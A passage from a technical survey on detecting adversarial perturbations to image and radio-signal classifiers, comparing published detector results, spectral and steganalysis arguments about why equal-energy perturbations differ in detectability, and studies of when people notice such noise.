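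Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, published a full grid of results for a detector that receives the image together with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output. The table gives the detector's accuracy on fast gradient sign perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would score 0.50. The paper numbers the perturbation strengths from 1 to 4 without stating the unit.

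| | Trained at 1 | Trained at 2 | Trained at 3 | Trained at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Tested at 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Tested at 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Tested at 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The detector trained at strength 4 was perfect at that strength but little better than guessing at strength 1. The one trained at strength 1 scored about 0.9 at every strength tested. Sign steps on a ten-class subset of ImageNet gave a similar result. A detector trained at strength 3 scored 0.60 when tested at strength 1, and one trained at strength 1 scored 0.89 when tested at strength 3.

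Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detectors trained on strong adversaries work well on weak ones, and Metzen and colleagues say something similar in their abstract. By "strong", Zhang and colleagues mean the type of attack, so a detector trained on an iterative attack also catches the simpler sign step. Their results suggest that a detector trained at a large budget does not work well at a small one.

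In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) placed a small detector after an inner layer that responds strongly to attacks, and tested the design on three classifiers. On LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, they trained detectors on the fast gradient sign method and on PGD at several strengths. The detectors trained on weaker PGD were consistently more robust. On ResNet-18, a larger network for CIFAR-10, a detector trained on seven steps of PGD at ε = 0.125 had an AUC of 1.000 against every PGD attack tested. One trained at ε = 8 had an AUC of 0.500 against the weakest attack, which is no better than chance. They call this pattern one-way transferability.

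Sterneck and colleagues' explanation is that the attack used in training sets the detector's boundary between clean and attacked images. A detector trained only on large disturbances treats small ones as clean, but one trained on small disturbances detects large ones even more easily. Their strongest attacks are hard to compare with others, since a budget of 8 would exceed the whole range of a 0 to 1 pixel scale.

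Some apparent failures of transfer come only from the choice of threshold. Sterneck and colleagues trained one detector on sign steps at ε = 3. Its accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.125 was 50.4%, although its AUC was 0.999. It gave the attacked images higher scores than the clean ones, but nearly all the scores were far below the usual threshold of 0.5. They found that a threshold of 0.001 would have caught over 99% of these attacks. Lowering the threshold would not help the detector trained at ε = 8, because its scores did not separate attacked images from clean ones at all.

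A detector trained on weak attacks can still make errors when tested on strong ones, even though training on weak attacks seems the safer choice for a defender. The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained at strength 1 made errors on about 9% of the images when tested at strength 4, where the attacks should be easy to see. If the test set was balanced and the detector caught all the attacks, it must have wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean images.

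Adjusting a detector to cover larger budgets can also increase false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports detectors that caught every attack on MNIST with a perturbation L2 norm up to 3.0. Their false-alarm rate was below 3% for norms up to 0.2, but about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. Clean images don't change with the attacker's budget, so the increase must come from the adjustment to the detector.

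### Testing inputs in batches

Attacked images may be detectable as a group even when the trace in each one is too faint to detect alone. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of incoming images with a set of clean reference images. Their test measures how widely the classifier's internal features spread within the batch, and how much each image's features vary when they add slight random noise to it. They set the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the incoming and reference images and recording the scores that arise by chance.

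At the 5% false-alarm rate used here, the test flags about one clean batch in 20. The detection rates below are for batches of 50 images, all sign-step attacks that had fooled the classifier. ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 are ImageNet classifiers with different designs.

| ε | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.0% | 13.5% | 100% |
| 2/255 | 84.2% | 31.2% | 100% |
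| 3/255 | 85.8% | 62.0% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 98.7% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 5/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for batches of images, so they are not comparable with detection rates for single images. Suppose that attacks shift an image's score by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. A test of one image at a 5% false-alarm rate would then catch about 9% of attacks. Averaging the scores of 50 independent images would increase the separation by a factor of √50, to 2.1 standard deviations, and raise the detection rate for the batch to 68%. Zhou and colleagues use more complicated statistics than an average, but larger batches improve detection with those too.

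At small budgets, the detection rate depended heavily on the type of attack. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the test detected 81% of the sign-step batches but only 30% of the AutoAttack batches and 22% of those from an iterative version of the sign step, although all three attacks had the same energy limit. Part of the difference may come from selection, since Zhou and colleagues kept only successful attacks and different attacks succeed on different images.

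More energy did not always make detection easier. On ViT-B-16, the part of the test that measures the spread of features detected 53% of sign-step batches at 1/255 and 81% at 3/255, but only 64% at 8/255. The combined test stayed at 100% because the noise-based part detected every batch.

Zhou and colleagues also plot detection against L2 budgets from 48/255 to 104/255, or about 0.19 to 0.41. A sign step on a CIFAR-10 image has the same L2 norms at L-infinity budgets of about 0.9/255 to 1.9/255. The test already detected the L2 version of the fast gradient attack almost perfectly at a norm of 0.19. It caught only 81% of batches perturbed by a sign step at 1/255, although that step has a norm of 0.22 and a third more energy.

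An attacker can weaken a batch test by mixing adversarial images with ordinary ones. For PGD at 4/255, the test flagged every batch in which 30 of the 50 images were adversarial, 90% of batches with 20, and 35% of batches with 10. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the share of adversarial images requires roughly four times as many images for equally reliable detection. The reference set has to grow as well, since enlarging only the batch brings diminishing returns. The defender still has to work out which images in a flagged batch are adversarial, and the statistical guarantee does not cover that step.

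### The dispute over 8/255

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, most often on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues argued in 2022 that this budget is unrealistically large. A simple detector caught nearly all such attacks on their network, but missed DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which fooled the network just as often. They worry that such a strong benchmark could hold back methods useful in practice.

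Other papers had raised similar doubts about large budgets. *Defense-GAN* (2018) points out that an attacker can easily succeed with a very large ε, but that the perturbation becomes more noticeable, and recommends judging attacks by their results at a small ε. In its tests, even people found it hard to recognise the class of some images at large ε. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that human observers identified more than 80% of images perturbed at 8/255, and suggests that such images may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

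RobustBench estimates how often a classifier keeps the right label under the worst perturbation within the budget. It isn't meant to measure stealth. A classifier that withstands every perturbation within 8/255 also withstands the fainter ones within 1/255, because the larger budget includes them. This guarantee doesn't cover attacks that change a few values by more than 8/255, as some minimum-norm attacks may.

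Lorenz and colleagues' detection rates support the objection, but they measured them on a network with ordinary training, and the leaderboard's top entries are adversarially trained. On MNIST, Schöttle and colleagues' filter caught far fewer attacks on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. If CIFAR-10 behaves similarly, attacks at 8/255 on the leading networks could be much harder to detect than Lorenz and colleagues' figures suggest. Lorenz and colleagues also tested their detectors on attacks that were not designed to evade detection.

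The objection applies more strongly to using a leaderboard score to predict practical risk. A classifier that fails at 8/255 may still withstand most attacks at 1/255, where detectors are weakest, but readers can't tell whether it does from a score at a single budget. Reporting accuracy at several budgets, along with detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, would give a better idea of that risk while keeping the worst-case test.

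## Why perturbations of equal energy differ in detectability

One perturbation can be much easier to detect than another with the same energy, because most images are far more predictable in some places and at some scales than at others. A small irregularity stands out in a clear sky, which hardly changes from one pixel to the next, but is hard to distinguish from the texture of a gravel path. The white-noise model leaves out these differences in predictability.

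### Weighting energy by the background

Statisticians describe a less uniform background with a covariance matrix, Σ. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each value, and the other entries show how strongly each pair of values rises and falls together. If the background is Gaussian with this covariance, the best test for a known δ is a threshold on δᵀΣ⁻¹x, and the separation becomes

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

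In white noise, this separation reduces to ‖δ‖₂/σ. Vio and Andreani (2021) derive the general form in *Everything you always wanted to know about matched filters*, a guide for astronomers. The perturbation's energy affects detectability only by changing this separation.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance σ² and their correlation is 0.95. Raising both by ε gives a squared separation of 2ε²/(1.95σ²), or about 1.03ε²/σ². Raising one and lowering the other by ε gives 2ε²/(0.05σ²), or 40ε²/σ². Both perturbations have an energy of 2ε², but the second has 6.2 times the separation because neighbouring pixels often brighten together and seldom change in opposite directions.

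If the background has the same statistics everywhere in the image, a Fourier transform turns the formula into a simple sum over frequencies:

separation² = Σ_f (perturbation's energy at frequency f) / (background's power at frequency f)

Energy contributes more to detectability at frequencies where the background is weak, because the detector divides by the background's power at each frequency. Vio and Andreani warn that this division becomes numerically unstable where the power is close to zero, so a working detector cannot fully exploit the quietest frequencies.

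An uneven background helps a defender who doesn't know the signs even more. For a CIFAR-10-sized input with σ = 0.1 and a sign step of 1/255, the energy test in white noise detects the perturbation only 6% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. The defender can do much better if 99% of the background's energy lies in half of the frequencies, with the total unchanged. If the signs are random, the perturbation's energy is spread about evenly over all frequencies, so the defender can concentrate on the quiet half. The best test of this kind raises the separation from 0.06 to 2.1 and the detection rate to about two thirds.

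### High frequencies in natural images

Photographs have an uneven spectrum of this kind. Low frequencies correspond to broad gradations of light and dark, and high frequencies to changes from one pixel to the next. According to *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images*, amplitude in natural scenes generally falls roughly as 1/f, so power, its square, falls as 1/f². *Multiscale relevance of natural images* measured an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies in patches of a photograph from the Okavango Delta in Botswana. At high frequencies, the camera's calibration, optical blur and later processing determined the shape of the spectrum.

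If the 1/f² law held at all frequencies, a random pattern of ±ε on a 224 × 224 image would have about 32 times the separation of a wave of equal energy with two cycles across and two down, or about a thousand times the squared separation. The real factor depends on the camera, since sensor noise adds power at high frequencies and blur removes it.

Comparing neighbouring pixels gives much the same result without a Fourier transform. If each pixel value changes by +ε or −ε independently, the difference between two neighbours stays the same half the time and changes by ±2ε the other half. The mean squared change is therefore ½ × (2ε)² = 2ε². For a sine wave of amplitude ε that repeats every P pixels, it is 2ε²·sin²(π/P). At P = 100 this is about 0.002ε², a thousandth of the value for independent signs, although the wave has half as much energy.

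The two calculations agree because taking differences multiplies the energy at each frequency f by roughly f², as does dividing by a 1/f² background. So for an ordinary photograph, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels of δ predicts detectability better than the sum of its squared values.

### Where attacks put their energy

The signs in a sign step come from the gradient, so they need not be independent of one another. Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*, measured the spectra of PGD perturbations on 5,000 images from a competition and on the CIFAR-10 test images. The clean images had most of their energy at low frequencies, while the perturbations had almost uniform spectra. A uniform spectrum contains as much energy at low frequencies as a random pattern would, although these perturbations are often called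 high-frequency noise. Their high-frequency part stands out because the images have so little energy there.

Taking the sign of the gradient also creates high frequencies. If the gradient were a sine wave, its sign would be a square wave, which has 81% of its energy at the original frequency and 19% at higher ones. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, encountered this effect when they tried to restrict attacks to chosen frequencies. Their perturbations stayed within the chosen range under an L2 budget but spread beyond it under an L-infinity budget.

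Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and are not inherently high. In normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, high frequencies influenced the output most, and adversarial training shifted the most influential frequencies lower. In networks for ImageNet and a smaller version of it, the most influential frequencies were already in the low to middle range. A similar shift might help explain why Schöttle and colleagues' neighbour-based filter caught so few attacks on an adversarially trained digit network, though Maiya and colleagues did not study digits.

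An attacker can also restrict a perturbation to low frequencies with little effect on its success rate. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that process images and text together, ran PGD at 8/255 on 400 samples. The attack succeeded on 81% of them without a frequency limit, 79% with only low frequencies and 82% with only high ones. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) produces low-frequency perturbations by changing an image generator's internal codes instead of pixel values. The generator's decoder turns these changes into broad, structured patterns, whereas ordinary gradient attacks on pixels retain more high-frequency content.

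These results count against detectors that assume the perturbation is high-frequency. Dang and Matsui (2019), in *Automated Detection System for Adversarial Examples with High-Frequency Noises Sieve*, blur each input and flag it if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction changes too much. They report detection rates of 99.7% to 100% in many settings on MNIST and ImageNet against sign-step and PGD attacks. Blurring would leave most of a low-frequency perturbation in place, so their detector would probably detect such perturbations less reliably.

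### A detector that measures pixel differences

Corbino turned the difference argument into a detector in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*. The detector computes T, the image's gradient energy divided by the sum of its squared pixel values. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness from pixel to pixel, not the gradient of the classifier's loss. The detector needs no training and no access to the classifier. Brightening or darkening an image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor doesn't change T.

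The test used one photograph of peppers at 227 × 227 pixels and an L-infinity bound of 16/255. SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, labelled the clean image "bell pepper" with a confidence of 0.41. A sign step changed the label to "doormat", and 20 steps of PGD changed it to "maraca" with a confidence close to 1. As a control, Corbino also added a smooth wave with the same maximum change. The test used four versions of the detector, each estimating the pixel-to-pixel change more accurately than the last.

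| Perturbation | T relative to the clean image, least accurate version | T relative to the clean image, most accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 4.09 × | 5.05 × |
| PGD | 1.94 × | 2.23 × |
| Smooth wave | 0.99 × | 0.99 × |

Corbino concludes that the detector responds to the perturbation's high frequency, not its amplitude. The control wave matches the sign step only in L-infinity norm. It is the product of two sines, so its mean squared change is ε²/4, which gives it a quarter of the sign step's energy and half its L2 norm before clipping. Doubling the wave's amplitude would match the energy, but its gradient energy would still be only about 1/650 of a random sign pattern's. The conclusion would therefore almost certainly hold with a fairer control.

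Corbino attributes the gap in detectability between the sign step and PGD to PGD moving many pixels by less than the full budget. For energy alone to explain the gap, the PGD perturbation would need to have less than a third of the sign step's energy. That seems low for an attack that usually ends near a corner of the L-infinity cube, so the PGD pattern may also have been smoother. Corbino did not publish the L2 norms needed to check the energy difference.

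A test on one image can't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. T also varies between clean photographs, so an untouched picture of gravel could easily have a higher T than an attacked picture of the sky. Smaller budgets would make this problem worse. If the perturbation's gradient energy simply adds to the image's, the increase in T is proportional to ε², so a ratio of 4.1 at 16/255 would fall to about 1.8 at 8/255, 1.2 at 4/255 and 1.05 at 2/255. Corbino also concedes that an attacker who tries to keep T low could bring it close to its clean value, though the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger ε.

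### Steganalysis

Steganalysts worked on this kind of problem long before anyone attacked image classifiers. Hiding a message in a photograph usually means changing many pixel values by one step, and the steganalyst has to find those changes without seeing the original. In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the tools of steganalysis to adversarial images, an idea they took from Goodfellow and colleagues' phrase "accidental steganography".

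Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on each of two standard sets of measurements. The smaller set, SPAM, has 686 numbers per image. It records the differences between adjacent pixels along eight directions and counts how often each difference follows each possible pair of earlier ones. In a natural image some of these sequences are much more common than others, and a perturbation changes the proportions. The larger set, SRM, has 34,671 numbers per image. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and counts patterns in the prediction errors.

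They also tested enhanced versions that give more weight to pixels where the attacked network's gradient is large, assuming an attack is more likely to change those pixels. That is reasonable for attacks such as DeepFool. But a sign step changes every value equally, so the improvement they found against it must have another cause.

The experiments used 40,000 ImageNet photographs and VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier. Liu and colleagues report the share of clean images that each detector accepted, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the false-alarm rates below.

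| Attack | SPAM: detection rate | SPAM: false-alarm rate | Enhanced SRM: detection rate | Enhanced SRM: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step, 2/255 | 94.3% | 5.1% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| Sign step, 8/255 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 99.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% | 14.5% | 95.3% | 5.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 67.8% | 30.4% | 93.4% | 7.7% |

At 2/255, these detectors did much better than the Fourier detector of Lorenz and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The enhanced SRM detector also caught the minimum-norm attacks that the Fourier detector missed. Image size may partly explain this, since Liu and colleagues say their method performs less well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have small images.

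Energy had little effect on the sign-step results. Raising the bound from 2/255 to 8/255 multiplies the energy by 16, but SPAM's separation rose only from 3.2 to 3.8, assuming the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width. In white noise, the energy test's separation would have grown 16-fold. SPAM counts only differences of up to three steps in either direction, which may be one reason it gains so little from larger changes.

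Liu and colleagues trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on. They suggest that a defender could run a series of detectors, one for each well-known attack, but they do not say how many false alarms the series would raise.

### Energy and detection in steganalysis

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, gave the defender a harder task. They trained three detectors only on sign-step images, then tested them on other attacks as well. They stored every attacked image with integer 8-bit pixel values. The attacks targeted a more recent classifier, EfficientNet-b0, using 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs. For the sign step, they increased ε only until the label changed, so the attack had no fixed budget.

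The strongest detector was SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis. It avoids the averaging between layers that would erase high-frequency detail. In the next table, L2 norms are in 8-bit steps and the false-alarm rate is 5%. PGD is the version with an L2 budget, and DDN is another minimum-norm attack.

| Attack | Attack success | Average L2 norm | Detection rate, SRM | Detection rate, colour SRM | Detection rate, SRNet |
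|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 89.7% | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 88.0% | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.7% | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 83.2% | 186 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

A sign step of 1/255 on an image of this size has an L2 norm of 388 in these units. The average here is lower, so many values must have been unchanged after rounding.

The sign step had about 12 times the energy of PGD, yet SRNet detected the two equally well. DDN had less than half the energy of the sign step, but all three detectors detected it more often. Energy made some difference to the plain SRM detector, which detected 72% of the sign-step images and 65% of the PGD images. Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the high detection rates that Liu and colleagues reported with SRM. They suggest that their own attacks were subtler or that rounding explains the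 discrepancy.

### How steganography helps an attacker

Steganographers try to make their changes where a detector is least likely to notice them. In this field, a "cost" expresses how much a change to a particular value adds to the risk of detection. One of the costs that Bonnet and colleagues used is

ℓ²/σᵢ²

where ℓ is the change to value i in 8-bit steps and σᵢ² is the estimated variance of the unpredictable part of the image at that point. Adding this up over the image gives δᵀΣ⁻¹δ for a background whose values are independent but have different variances. The cost comes from a Gaussian model of images that Sedighi, Cogranne and Fridrich (2016) proposed in *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability*, where they used it to calculate how well the best possible detector could do.

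Suppose half of an image is sky with σᵢ = 1 and half is foliage with σᵢ = 10, and the attack moves every value by two steps. Each sky value adds (2/1)² = 4 to the total and each foliage value adds (2/10)² = 0.04, so the sky accounts for 99% of the total. If the attack put the same energy entirely into the foliage, the total would fall to about a fiftieth and the separation to about a seventh. The perturbation might also become less effective against the classifier, so the attacker may need more energy.

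Bonnet and colleagues started from the PGD attack and used several cost functions to round the perturbation to whole steps while keeping the image misclassified. The false-alarm rate was again 5%, and the attack's success rate was between 88% and 89% throughout.

| What the rounding minimises | Average L2 norm | Detection rate, colour SRM | Detection rate, SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
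| Cost based on local texture | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| ℓ²/σᵢ² | 114 | 72.0% | 82.6% |
| A similar cost, coordinated between neighbours | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

The last version had almost eight times the energy of the first and was far harder to detect. The share of images that fooled both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. On an adversarially trained version of the classifier, SRNet's detection rate also fell, from 87.5% to 14.2%, as the average norm rose from 112 to 243.

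Moving changes into textured regions helped the attacker only modestly. Detection fell sharply with the last cost, which favours changes that have the same sign as those nearby or in the other colour channels. This fits the difference argument, since neighbouring values that change together keep the same differences between them. The colour SRM detector flagged these images less often than clean ones.

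Bonnet and colleagues conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender. Their results support this for detectors trained only on sign steps. A detector trained on the coordinated perturbations might do considerably better, but they leave that experiment to future work.

### Staying inside a radio signal's band

A radio signal occupies a limited band of frequencies, and a receiver picks up little except noise outside that band. If the signal is 10 decibels above the noise inside the band, the background there, signal plus noise, has 11 times the power of the background outside. Perturbation energy outside the band therefore adds 11 times as much to the squared separation as the same energy inside it.

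*Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to keep its energy inside the signal's frequency band. In simulations with eight modulation types, about a hundredth of this attack's energy fell outside the band, compared with between a quarter and a third for sign steps, PGD and universal perturbations. Under the paper's definition of the band, a perturbation with a flat spectrum would have roughly three quarters of its energy outside, so even the ordinary attacks concentrated energy at the signal's frequencies.

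All the attacks had the same L-infinity budget, but the focused one had about a quarter of the sign step's total energy and roughly a hundredth of its energy outside the band. It still did more damage to the classifier than the other attacks, except that PGD was slightly stronger when the signal was more than 10 decibels above the noise. This advantage depended on knowing the target network. Against an unfamiliar network, the focused attack lost more of its effect than any of the others, and the researchers had to train it on several networks at once to restore that effect.

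Wen and colleagues compared attacks of equal power, all 20 decibels below the signal, against an eavesdropper who filters out everything outside the signal's band. Before filtering, the sign step fooled the classifier on 91.9% of signals, and an attack restricted to the band fooled it on 92.8%. After filtering, the sign step fooled it on 41.1% and the restricted attack on 90.2%. The filter reduced the sign step's power relative to the signal by 1.6 decibels, or about 31%, which is close to the 32.5% it would remove from a flat spectrum.

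Wen and colleagues argue that a measure of concealment should count only the energy that survives the filter. By their measure, the best hidden of several equally powerful perturbations is the one with the most energy inside the band.

Neither group tested a detector. A receiver that can decode the legitimate signal could also subtract it, which would leave the band quiet and remove much of the advantage of hiding a perturbation there.

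## What people can see

Software can count pixel differences and compute spectra, while people inspect a photograph by eye, so each may detect perturbations that the other misses. In studies of ordinary photographs, most people start to notice perturbations at around 4/255, but an attack on an undefended network can succeed with a much smaller one.

### Noticing noise in photographs

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people recruited online to judge whether pictures of birds had been altered. Each participant saw ten photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, each in a clean version and four versions attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for a total of 50 images. Before starting, they saw clean images next to one strongly and one faintly perturbed example.

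Redgrave and Czajka do not name the attack behind the survey images. They test their networks with AutoAttack and train them with PGD, so they probably used one of these to make the images rather than the single sign step. Both attacks usually end near a corner of the L-infinity cube, so the L2 norms should be close to the upper limits in this table. The accuracies are for networks tested under AutoAttack without adversarial training.

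| ε | L2 norm, at most | ResNet50 accuracy | DenseNet121 accuracy | Human detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | 73.7% | 76.9% | – |
| 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.15% | 0.05% | very poor |
| 2/255 | 3.04 | 0.00% | 0.00% | poor |
| 4/255 | 6.09 | 0.00% | 0.01% | more than half |
| 8/255 | 12.17 | 0.00% | 0.00% | over 80% |

A detection rate of 80% would mean a separation of only about 1.1 if participants also flagged 40% of clean images, but 2.5 if they flagged 5%. Redgrave and Czajka give the clean-image rate only in a chart, but their description of the faintest attacks suggests that it was low. Participants almost never flagged images perturbed at 1/255, and they probably flagged clean images about as rarely, since the two look nearly the same.

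The survey made detection easier than it would be in practice. Four in five images were attacked, participants knew that some were, and they saw every bird in five versions. Someone who sees a single picture and has no reason to suspect an attack would probably notice less.

Against these undefended networks, raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 makes the attack more visible but barely more effective. A larger budget helps much more against adversarially trained networks. The most resistant DenseNet121 in the study classified 60.7% of clean images correctly. Of those images, attacks changed the label of 30% at 2/255, 56% at 4/255, and 87% at 8/255. To fool this network on most of them, an attacker has to use a budget that most people notice.

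Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found a similar threshold by a different method. Their participants started from a clean photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different. Of 68 people, 42 passed the attention checks. For the sign step on the panda, the median total change needed was 1,068,581 on the 0 to 255 scale, an average of about 4/255 for each of the image's 268,203 values. Participants could return to the original at any time, which a real inspector usually cannot do.

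Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) had earlier put the threshold much higher. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, they estimated that sign steps on ImageNet photographs become visible at about 15/255, which has 14 times the energy of a step at 4/255. For optimiser-made perturbations, which were concentrated on the main object, they put the threshold at an average change of 15/255 and a largest change of 100/255. They based these figures on looking through a few hundred images themselves, and called them rough estimates that depend heavily on the image and the network.

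### Printed ballots

A recent study of voting machines also used a higher threshold. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They made examples against four classifiers at several strengths, printed and scanned them, and asked six US election-security experts who viewed them which noise levels were undetectable. The most common choices were 16/255 for the L-infinity attack and 2 for the L2 attack.

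Each bubble image is greyscale and has 40 × 50 pixels, so N is 2,000 and √N is 44.7. An L-infinity budget of 16/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 2.81, while an L2 budget of 2 corresponds to 11.4/255 per pixel. The first budget allows about twice the energy of the second. Clipping may account for much of this gap. If half the pixels were already white and the attack tried to brighten them, clipping would reduce the norm at 16/255 to 1.98. The experts also judged examples at widely spaced strengths, with nothing between 16/255 and 32/255, so neither threshold is precise.

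Printing is the most likely reason that the threshold was higher than in the bird survey. The image type alone would suggest a lower threshold, because noise should be easier to see on plain white paper than on a bird's feathers. Kamal and colleagues compared the perturbations before and after printing and scanning, and found a root-mean-square difference of 0.062 for the L-infinity attack. The perturbation itself has a root-mean-square size of at most 0.063, so printing and scanning introduced an error about as large as the perturbation.

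Kamal and colleagues also had a different purpose. They wanted noise that would not make a voter think somebody had filled in or tampered with the ballot, and a voter could see faint specks without thinking that. Their panel had only six members, who disagreed. Across the four classifiers, the panel's 24 choices for the L-infinity attack ranged from 4/255 to 32/255, and only ten were 16/255. They report no false-alarm rate for clean ballots.

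Visibility also depended on the network under attack. For CaiT, a transformer network, all six experts put the limit of undetectable noise at 4/255 or 8/255, but Kamal and colleagues applied the overall figure of 16/255 to every classifier. At that budget, the printed L-infinity attack caused no errors in two of the four networks. It cut the accuracy of a simple linear classifier to 58% and that of CaiT to 54%, but the noise used against CaiT was at least twice as strong as any expert had considered undetectable.

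### Why equal norms can look different

The L2 norm and the peak signal-to-noise ratio don't depend on where in the image the changes are. If half a photograph is clear sky and half is gravel, a perturbation of ±8/255 confined to either half gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 33 dB. But people see it as grain in the sky and miss it in the gravel, an effect vision scientists call masking. The steganographers' formula ℓ²/σᵢ² makes a similar adjustment for software detectors.

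Sen and colleagues varied the pattern and location of the changes but did not test masking. Besides the sign step and PGD, they used artificial perturbations that lightened dark values and darkened bright ones by a fixed amount. The table gives some of their median thresholds, with L2 norms calculated on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Picture | Perturbation | Values changed | Just-noticeable change per value | L2 norm |
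|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Sign step | 268,203 | 4/255 | 8.1 |
| Panda | Lower contrast everywhere | 268,203 | 9.5/255 | 19.3 |
| Cat | Central 8 × 12 pixel rectangle | 288 | 35/255 | 2.3 |
| Cat | Central 101 × 101 pixel rectangle | 30,603 | 12/255 | 8.2 |
| Cat | Scattered red values | 288 | 62/255 | 4.1 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37/255 | 2.5 |

The two panda perturbations change almost every value by the same amount, so at equal strength they have the same energy and L-infinity norm. Yet people tolerated 5.6 times as much energy in the smooth loss of contrast as in the sign step. In the cat picture, people noticed changes around the eyes sooner than equally large changes scattered over the picture, presumably because viewers look at eyes.

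Neither common norm works well, because no single L-infinity or L2 threshold fits both rectangles. People noticed the large rectangle at about a third of the change per value that the small one required, but at 12.5 times the energy.

A p-norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. The L2 norm has p = 2, and the L-infinity norm is the limit as p grows. For the two rectangles, the thresholds differ by a factor of 3.5 in the L2 norm and 2.9 in the L-infinity norm, but only 1.6 at p = 3. Sen and colleagues found that p = 3 gave the most consistent thresholds over all their data. They still reject every p-norm as a model of perception, because people's thresholds differed between perturbations that no p-norm can distinguish, such as those on and off the cat's eyes.

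In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether people could still recognise what attacked images showed. In three studies with 399 participants in total, separate groups labelled clean images and two kinds of attacked image. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made one kind as similar to the original as possible and the other as different as possible, as measured by structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images.

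| CIFAR-10 condition | Clean | High SSIM | Low SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |

The percentages are the participants' labelling accuracy. The L2 experiment is more useful for judging energy, because every perturbation had a norm of exactly 6 and so an energy of 36. With the energy fixed, changing the pattern lowered people's accuracy by 32 percentage points. But both budgets were large. An L2 norm of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of about 28/255, and a person who labels such an image correctly may still see that something is wrong with it.

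A large norm doesn't guarantee a visible difference either. Sharif and colleagues point to slightly shifted and rotated CIFAR-10 pictures from earlier work, which looked much like the originals but were at least 15.8 away from them in L2 distance. That distance corresponds to more than 80 times the energy of a sign step at 8/255. A viewer who can't compare such a picture with the original has little reason to suspect that it was slightly rotated.

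Researchers disagree about whether image-quality measures solve the problem. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) reports an experiment with human viewers and concludes that such measures are a solid alternative to norms. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM did not fit their thresholds and that the 3-norm was more consistent. The test images may explain part of the disagreement, since Sen and colleagues included artificial patterns that no ordinary attack would produce. Sharif and colleagues also found that SSIM can mislead. It was 0.89 for two pictures of different animals, but only 0.77 for one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

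### People and software compared

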